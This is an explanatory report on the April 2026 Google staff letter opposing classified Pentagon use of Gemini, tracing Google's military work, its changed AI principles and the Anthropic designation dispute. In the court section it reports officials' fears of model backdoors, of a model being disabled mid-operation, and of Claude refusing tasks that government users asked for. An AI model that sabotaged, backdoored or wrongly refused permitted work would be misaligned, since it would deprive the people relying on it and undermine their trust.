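# The April 2026 letter from Google staff against classified Pentagon AI work

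## Google, DeepMind and military work from 2014 to 2025

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees sent a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him not to let the US military use the company's artificial intelligence for classified work. Google was negotiating such use with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and signed an agreement the same day. Many of the signatories worked at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's AI models. More than 20 signatories were directors or vice presidents, according to the organisers' statement reported in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Their demand did not cover an existing contract under which military staff were already using Google's AI on unclassified systems.

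The argument relied partly on promises that Google and DeepMind had made since 2014, some of which Google had dropped before the letter went out.

### The company and the terms

Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, is best known for its search engine. Its Google Cloud division rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations, including governments and armed forces. Gemini is Google's family of large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and other data. They answer questions, summarise documents, write software and, as "agents", carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Google formed Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, in 2023 by merging its research group Google Brain with DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, runs the combined laboratory. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research in 2018,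 was by 2026 its chief scientist and one of the leaders of the Gemini project.

A classified workload is computing done on secret government data, inside networks closed to people without security clearance. The work might be summarising a secret budget or sorting possible targets. Some of these networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet or to the supplier's own systems. The signatories singled out classified work because they believed Google would be unable to see what the military did with Gemini on classified networks. "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," one organiser said in a statement that AFP carried.

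An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners often use a narrower term, "lethal autonomous weapon", for a machine that finds and kills a person without a human making the final decision. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, excludes from the narrower class the drones of the time, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons. Gemini does not meet either definition. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Fortune reporter Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that current language models are too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone. He worried that contracts signed now would set the terms for more capable systems later.

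Domestic mass surveillance means a government watching its own population in bulk, rather than particular people it has grounds to suspect. AI can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of a person's life, and do so for many people at once. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can legally buy such records from commercial data brokers and feed them into an AI system. If they are right, a promise to obey the law does not rule out such surveillance.

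### The condition on the sale of DeepMind

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that would match or exceed people at every kind of intellectual task. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating the terms and wanted Google's money and computers without giving up control of the research.

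One of the terms concerned military and intelligence work. Hassabis has described it as a guarantee that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve "military or intelligence purposes", according to *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), an essay by a research scientist who left the laboratory in June 2026. The condition as he described it covered every military or intelligence purpose, even harmless ones, but it applied only to technology DeepMind made. Google could still sell its other technology to anyone, and its work for the Pentagon in the next few years would have broken the condition only if it used DeepMind's technology.

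The founders also obtained a second protection, which writers sometimes conflate with the first. According to an anonymous source of Hodson's, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if it was ever built. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies about the board after the sale and got one on-the-record reply, in January 2016, when Hassabis said the board was internal, had convened and was "progressing very well". So outsiders could not check how the board worked, and they knew about the military condition mainly from Hassabis's own account.

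By 2025 the condition had lapsed. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview for TIME, Perrigo (2025) said to Hassabis that he had signed a contract barring military use, that the company had since restructured, and that the US and Israeli militaries were now among the buyers of DeepMind's technology. Hassabis denied having compromised but did not dispute this description. Neither the date the condition ended nor the legal step that ended it is public. The 2023 merger made the condition hard to sustain. While DeepMind was a separate research company, Google could keep DeepMind's inventions out of the products it sold to governments. Once DeepMind was building Gemini, its work was Google's main AI product.

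### Project Maven

The first large staff revolt over military work concerned Project Maven and did not involve DeepMind. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to apply image recognition to drone video, because drones film far more than analysts can watch. The software picked out objects in the footage and marked them for a person to look at. Google supplied some of the technology, and its role became public in March 2018.

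Google said in its defence that the software flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only. Many employees did not accept that this work was non-offensive, since finding a vehicle or a person on film can be an early step towards firing at them. Nolan describes the analysis as part of the military's targeting workflows. Roughly 4,000 staff signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the project and commit Google never to build technology for warfare. At least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

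In June 2018 Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, which was worth only a few million dollars and so cost little to give up. It continued the work already under way until the contract expired in March 2019. Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military and intelligence customers, then took over the work. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has since made Maven a core military system with multi-year funding. The employees had got Google out of the project, but their petition to Google could not have stopped the project itself.

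### The principles and the pledge of 2018

Days after the decision on Maven, as AP reported at the time, Pichai published a set of AI Principles. The post listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and keeping AI under "appropriate human direction and control", and then four kinds of application in which Google would not design or deploy AI:

- technologies that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm", with the proviso that where there was a material risk of harm Google would go ahead only if the benefits substantially outweighed it, and would build in safety constraints;
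- weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury;
- tools that collect or exploit information in order to carry out surveillance of a kind that breaks "internationally accepted norms";
- anything built for a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles" of human rights and international law.

These exclusions were narrower than the Maven petitioners had wanted. In the same post, Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with governments and the military in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He added that the company would look for more such work. Google had never said it would leave defence, so what some later called its "return" was a change in the scale and kind of its work.

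The wording also left room for argument. The weapons test was based on a technology's principal purpose or its implementation. A general-purpose tool has no single principal purpose, so a seller could argue that the first half of the test did not apply to it. The second half was harder to avoid, because an army that built the same tool into a system for choosing targets would have implemented it to facilitate injury, and Google had promised not to "deploy" AI in that area. The surveillance standard was "internationally accepted norms", which the post did not define. Google alone decided whether a contract passed, with no outside body to appeal to.

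A month later, on 18 July 2018, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, announced the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. The signatories called on governments to pass laws against such weapons and said that in the meantime they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the day of the announcement, according to Conn.

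DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, and The Next Web (2018) reported that its three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, signed as individuals. Dean also signed as an individual, and both the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) and Common Dreams (2018) name him among the supporters. The organisers' announcement lists DeepMind as a corporate signatory but not Google as a whole. Hassabis and Dean, who would be leading Google's AI work in 2026, had therefore made a personal commitment that a change in company policy could not release them from. The pledge had no enforcement mechanism, however, and its scope depended on the meaning of "support". Building a missile's guidance software plainly counts as supporting an autonomous weapon, but the text leaves open whether selling a general-purpose model to a military that may later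 use it in such a weapon does too.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, a single contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years to run much of the Pentagon's cloud computing. Google said it had no assurance that the work would fit its AI Principles, and that it lacked government security certifications required for parts of the contract. It also said it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had been willing to divide it among several suppliers. The withdrawal is therefore weaker evidence of principle than it appeared in the headlines, because Google could not then have carried out the whole contract and still wanted some of the work.

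### Back into defence contracts

The Pentagon later divided the work. It cancelled JEDI in 2021 after a long legal fight between Amazon and Microsoft, and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. In December 2022 Google won a share of this contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The contract is worth up to $9 billion in total, and the four companies compete for individual orders. It covers computing at every level of classification, from unclassified to top secret. Google had therefore accepted the principle of hosting classified military data more than three years before staff wrote to Pichai about Gemini. It had not yet agreed to put its most capable AI models on those networks.

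Employee protest had meanwhile shifted to Google's work for the Israeli government. Under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon supply the government with cloud services. Opposition grew during the war in Gaza. On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's New York office and in the office of the head of Google Cloud in Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. The company said it had dismissed them for disrupting their colleagues' work, but the organisers said some had taken no part in the protests.

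Google answered that Israeli ministries used its ordinary commercial cloud under its ordinary terms of service, and that the contract was not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence. In 2024, two years before the staff letter against classified Pentagon work, Google was citing the absence of classified work as a reason staff need not worry.

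About 200 DeepMind employees, some 5% of the laboratory, signed an internal letter dated 16 May 2024, a month after the firings. The letter became public that August. The signatories asked the company to drop its military contracts, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent those users from regaining it. *Deep conflict at DeepMind* (GZERO Media, 2024) noted that the letter did not name an army but linked to a report on Google's contract to supply cloud services and AI to the Israeli military. GZERO Media judged the letter unlikely to change anything at a company with billions of dollars in military contracts. The signatories were a small minority, but DeepMind had joined Google on a promise that its technology would not be put to any military use, and they could still cite Google's published principles.

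In May 2024, the *AI Principles* on Google's website still had the same four exclusions as Pichai's 2018 post. Google had added a sentence after them: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

### The rewriting of the principles in February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the document. The new *AI Principles* have three headings, "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together", and no list of excluded applications. The new text does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance".

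| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No AI for weapons or other technology mainly meant or used to injure people | No mention |
| Surveillance | No AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes their widely accepted principles | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles, among other aims |
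| Risk of harm | Proceed only where benefits substantially outweigh risks, with safety constraints | Develop and deploy where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

The last two rows have barely changed. Google had always weighed benefits against risks, but in 2018 it also set limits that, at least on paper, no benefit could override. In 2025 it kept the weighing and removed the limits. This helps explain Hassabis's claim, in his interview with Perrigo two months later, that nothing about the principles had changed. The third row shows a subtler loss. Google had previously ruled out building technology whose purpose broke international law. Under the new text, international law is one of several things that Google's oversight procedures are supposed to align its work with.

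Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a specialist research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and that governments and standards bodies had by then published frameworks that companies could draw on. Most of the press coverage picked up their next argument, that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security". They said Google would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It would also consider whether a customer wanted something custom-built or only widely available general-purpose technology,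 a consideration already in the 2018 principles.

They did not mention in the post that the list of exclusions was being removed. Readers found out by comparing the old page with the new one, as SiliconANGLE (2025) did the same day. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

The reasons in the post partly explain why Google would want to do more for the armed forces of democratic countries. They also explain the removal of the weapons clause fairly well, since a rule about a technology's "principal purpose" is hard to apply to a model that can draft an email or analyse a battlefield. They explain the removal of the surveillance clause much less well. That clause had excluded only surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, so a company that meant to respect human rights, as Hassabis and Manyika said theirs did, would have given up little by keeping it.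 Google could answer that its remaining commitment to international law covers the same surveillance, but then the clause was redundant, and the post gives no reason for removing it.

A year later, Google (2026) still described its work as guided by the 2025 principles. The company kept product policies and terms of use that prohibited illegal uses, among other things. But its published principles no longer ruled out any military application by name, and to forbid the Pentagon a particular use of Gemini, Google would have to get the Pentagon to agree to the restriction in a contract.

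## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use, July 2025 to April 2026

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic, a Google rival that makes the Claude models, even though Anthropic's terms still ruled out two military uses. By January 2026, the Pentagon had decided to stop accepting suppliers' restrictions on how it used their AI.

### The 2025 agreements and GenAI.mil

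On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok models. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, according to CDAO (2025), but the Pentagon did not have to spend that much.

The fullest account of Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. It cleared Anthropic to support classified projects after 18 months of vetting.

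Anthropic's usage policy, the list of things a customer agrees not to do with a product, was looser for the military than for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Lin found that before the dispute the Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security risk.

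On 9 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gave Pentagon staff access to Google's Gemini. The Pentagon meant it for all of its roughly three million military and civilian personnel. Arroyo (2025), in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, reported that Hegseth had described it as suitable for writing documents and doing research, and as authorised for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. In March 2026 Google began offering the same workforce Gemini agents, also only on unclassified systems. The April letter did not oppose this unclassified work.

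### The memo of 9 January 2026

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy, a six-page memorandum from Hegseth to senior Pentagon leaders. He wanted an "AI-first" force and named seven leading projects. One would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another was GenAI.mil, which he now wanted to offer "at all classification levels". Gemini already ran on the unclassified version, so Google could expect the Pentagon to ask for it on classified versions too.

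The passage on limits set by suppliers comes near the end, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Under Secretary of War for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The order did not distinguish between classified and unclassified work.

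The legal experts Nolan spoke to consider it lawful for agencies to buy Americans' records from data brokers. A company whose usage policy forbids mass surveillance can object if an agency uses its model to search those records in bulk, but it has no contractual ground to object once it has agreed to any lawful use. According to Defense One (2026), a use of AI in weapons would need to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

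Hegseth did not define "lawful" in the memo or give anyone outside the Pentagon the power to settle disputes about it. In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers would decide first, and a supplier that disagreed would have to go to court, if it learned of the use at all. Suppliers also could not rely on Pentagon internal rules that were stricter than the law, because Hegseth told his AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo.

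The clause dealt with contracts, but a model may also refuse a request because its developers trained it to, and the memo was less clear about such refusals. Hegseth ruled out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interfered with truthful answers, but he did not mention refusals for safety reasons. The rest of the memo suggests that he would have had little tolerance for them. "The risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," he wrote, alignment being the work of making a model reliably do what people intend. He also wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

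### The two limits that Anthropic kept

The Pentagon had been pressing Anthropic for these terms since the autumn of 2025, before Hegseth made them general policy. In talks about whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to remove every usage restriction and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, from early December until 4 March.

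Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Another concern was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic considered existing law an inadequate safeguard against surveillance because legislators had not written it with AI's abilities in mind. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values and founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

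Pentagon officials focused mainly on who should decide. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Michael said, for example, that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility, which it was, but it also left Anthropic to decide whether to grant the exception, and a commander in the middle of an operation may have no time to ask. The complaint about a veto is weaker against a fixed ban agreed in advance, although the two sides could still disagree about whether it covered a given operation.

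Michael thought this had already happened. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation that the contract clearly permitted. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding meant for suppliers that endanger military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two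 threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the second treats it as essential to them.

On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and went further, barring every contractor, supplier or partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

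The formal letter, dated 3 March, was narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces, but did not repeat the post's ban on all dealings with the company. Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter. That morning he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

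Anthropic is the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Congress passed the main law behind the designation in 2010 because it feared that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert military computer systems. The Pentagon's early instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A central question in the lawsuits was whether such descriptions could apply to an American company that wanted different contract terms.

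### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Google and OpenAI employees, acting in a personal capacity, were among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | The law of 2010 on Pentagon purchases for national security systems | A supply-chain security law of 2018 |
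| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the measures for the time being | 8 April: judges refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin ruled for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Next step | Government appeal against the March ruling, still open in October | Anthropic's request of 13 October for a rehearing by the full court |

In March Lin called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech (Law360, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al*, 2026). She said that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*).

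Lin developed the point in her August judgment. Anthropic had no right to a contract, because the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but the government could not impose penalties reaching far beyond the contract because the company had criticised it. She noted that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the posts by Trump and Hegseth. In it he warned of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude in the middle of a war. The government later accepted that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and relied instead on the argument that it could not trust the company. Lin did not believe that officials really feared sabotage. She pointed to the threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's email of 4 March and the government's continuing interest in Mythos, a new Anthropic model for cybersecurity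 work. She cited news reports that in April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos.

The judges in Washington gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgment. In April they refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing military purchases of AI during an active conflict. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

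The majority relied partly on Claude's trained restrictions, which the judges noted had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quoted Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed.

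Lin had found the evidence for such a fear very weak. The one case of refusals she discussed, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix it. She also found that the company could not see, change or switch off a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems. It could only supply a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use.

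This is a good answer to the fear of sabotage during an operation, but a weaker one to Katsas's worry about how Anthropic might design Claude. A company could train its next model to refuse more, and under the January memo the Pentagon planned to adopt new models within weeks of their release. Testing should catch many such refusals, though perhaps not one that appears only in an unusual situation. The same is true of any AI company's models, including those of a supplier that has signed an any-lawful-use clause. Anthropic differed in having openly said which uses it objected to, so a company could come under suspicion for being candid about its limits.

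Anthropic made a related argument when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It said the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticized the majority for basing key parts of its reading on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably take the case. The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

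At the start of December 2026, each side had won one case. Lin's judgment struck down the designation under the 2010 law and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic. The designation under the 2018 law stood, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding the company's products from defence work. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official had restated the ban after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cast doubt on it.

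### xAI, OpenAI and the talks with Google

The other companies were making their decisions in late February, before any of these rulings. xAI moved first. In January, during a visit to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, Hegseth had announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its classified and unclassified networks. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, saw this plan as part of a rapid spread of AI through the whole department. In the last week of February, just before Anthropic's deadline, xAI was reported to have accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work.

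OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It said the deal preserved limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly through a "safety layer" of technical controls. Amodei told his staff in a memo, which soon leaked, that this was "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about the deal was "straight up lies". He was attacking a competitor on a very bad day for his own company, so his memo is poor evidence of what the contract contained.

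OpenAI also faced criticism from its users and some of its employees, many of whom thought it had taken advantage of a rival's punishment. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the announcement and promised to revise the terms, mainly to state more plainly that the Pentagon would not use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon was evidently willing to discuss wording on surveillance with a supplier that had accepted its general standard. Michael's email of 4 March shows that it was still discussing such wording with Anthropic too, so the gap between the two companies' positions may have been smaller than the difference in their treatment suggests.

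Google had more at stake in the dispute than the other suppliers. It was both a Pentagon contractor and an investor in Anthropic, which listed Google as an affiliate in its disclosure to the California court. If the Pentagon had enforced Hegseth's February ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, Google might have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Lin's March ruling removed that risk, at least for the time being. But on 8 April the judges in Washington left the other designation in force, which showed that a company that resisted the Pentagon could lose its defence business for months while the courts considered the matter.

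Later that month, the press reported that Google was close to its own agreement to put Gemini on classified networks. The Pentagon's deadline for writing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts was less than three months away.

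## How Google staff tried to prevent a deal, February to April 2026

On 26 February 2026, the day before Anthropic's deadline, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, posted a warning in the laboratory's internal discussion channel. He cited press reports that Google had already agreed to allow all lawful uses of Gemini for unclassified work, had removed some of the model's restrictions, and was "close" to allowing all lawful uses for classified work. He told colleagues that the word "lawful" would protect very little, because the Pentagon also considered its strikes off the coast of Venezuela lawful, and these had killed more than 150 people. The message drew more than 125 heart reactions, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Turner believed that Google disapproved of organising in its large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted and approached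 them privately.

Google staff signed two appeals that week, a public letter that OpenAI employees also signed and a private petition. Both asked Google to hold to the limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic was defending. Neither asked Google to stay out of all classified work, as the April letter did, or to withdraw Gemini from the Pentagon's unclassified systems.

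### The February letter and the Dean petition

The public letter "We Will Not Be Divided" called on the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" against the Pentagon's demands. Its organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They verified each signature but let signatories withhold their names from the public.

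The signatories argued mainly that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A company that refuses alone may lose the contract to a rival, so each has a reason to accept first. That reason mostly disappears if each is confident that the other will refuse. But the letter could only show what some employees wanted, and their executives would make the decision. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, barely a day after the letter appeared. xAI, whose leaders the letter did not address, had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's standard. If Google still refused, only Anthropic would be refusing with it.

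The number of signatures rose so fast that reports from the same few days give different totals. Axios counted more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening of 26 February. The Decoder reported 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* put the total at over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, with about half of the signatories named.

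Later reports give only a combined number of signatories for the two companies. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports nearly 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports nearly a thousand. In the early counts, Google's share ranged from just under 80% to almost 90%. If Google's share stayed in that range, between about 700 and 900 of its employees signed. Even 900 would be less than half a percent of the nearly 200,000 people employed by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

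Turner wrote the private petition and addressed it to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The signatories asked him to do all he could to prevent a deal that crossed two "basic red lines": surveillance of American citizens and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Firstpost overstated their request when it described the petition as a demand that Google distance itself from military entanglements.

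The New York Times, which obtained the text, reported more than 100 signatures, and Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* repeated that figure two months later. Turner says he and a few friends collected about 250 from DeepMind and Google Research within a day or two. Both figures may be right, because the newspaper probably reported on the petition while people were still signing it. The Decoder was already citing the New York Times when it put the February letter at 175 Google signatures.

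According to a footnote to the petition, many signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of "any citizens of the world" but had left this out of their demands "to increase the probability of achieving our request". Turner later regretted the choice because he thought they had made a concession before any negotiation began.

### Jeff Dean's posts and the court brief

Turner thought Google would listen if it risked losing someone it could not replace, but he did not expect Pichai to respond to ethical appeals or even to the resignation of a hundred ordinary engineers. Dean, Google's 30th employee, helped lead the Gemini project and had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. Turner had first contacted him on 9 February about Google's sale of cloud services to US immigration enforcement. At Dean's suggestion, Turner emailed Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of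 Google Cloud, but none of them replied. Dean agreed to meet him for lunch in March.

Dean had also publicly supported limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in two posts on X, hours after Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum, according to Telecom Live's *Google AI scientist Jeff Dean may have just agreed with what Anthropic*. In one post, he endorsed a comment by the Harvard professor Boaz Barak that "the last thing" Barak wanted was for the government to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Dean also wrote that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment", which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and that it discourages free expression. The passages the press quoted do not mention Google's own talks with the Pentagon.

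On 9 March Dean went further and signed an amicus brief (a submission by outsiders to a lawsuit) supporting Anthropic. More than 30 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed it. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (2026), they signed in their personal capacities and were asking for permission to file the brief in Judge Lin's court. Nolan reported that they argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". According to Turner's summary, they also gave their expert opinion, as people at competing laboratories, that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate.

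Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, put the brief together. Turner says that 18 signatories came from Google DeepMind, that he was responsible for eight of those, and that he approached Dean after an organiser encouraged him to. He also sent several memos to Google's lawyers urging the company to file its own brief. He argued that if the government got away with threatening Anthropic, it could use the same threat against Google in every later negotiation. Google did not file a brief, although Microsoft did.

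The staff brief was about the government's treatment of Anthropic and contained no demands of Google, but it affected Google's talks, if the New York Times is right. The newspaper reported on 18 March, in an article that *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the talks said this was because Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 after staff protests. A former official said the brief had added to the concern, and that some in the administration feared Google might agree to wide use of its AI and then "bow out again".

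Turner believes that his recruiting for the brief helped cause this hesitation. The evidence for that comes from one unnamed former official, and the hesitation did not last. It may also have worked against the signatories, because a supplier whose customers suspect it of backing out has a reason to offer them terms that make it hard to back out.

### Turner's 25-page proposal

Turner expected Pichai to answer with vague promises if Dean confronted him. He wanted Dean to have specific terms to insist on, so he took several days of holiday to write them and got comments from experts in military and surveillance law. He later published a generic version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner, 2026), in which "The Company" could be any supplier of both cloud services and AI. The framework contains two standards for what government customers may do with the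 AI, and a system for checking contracts against them.

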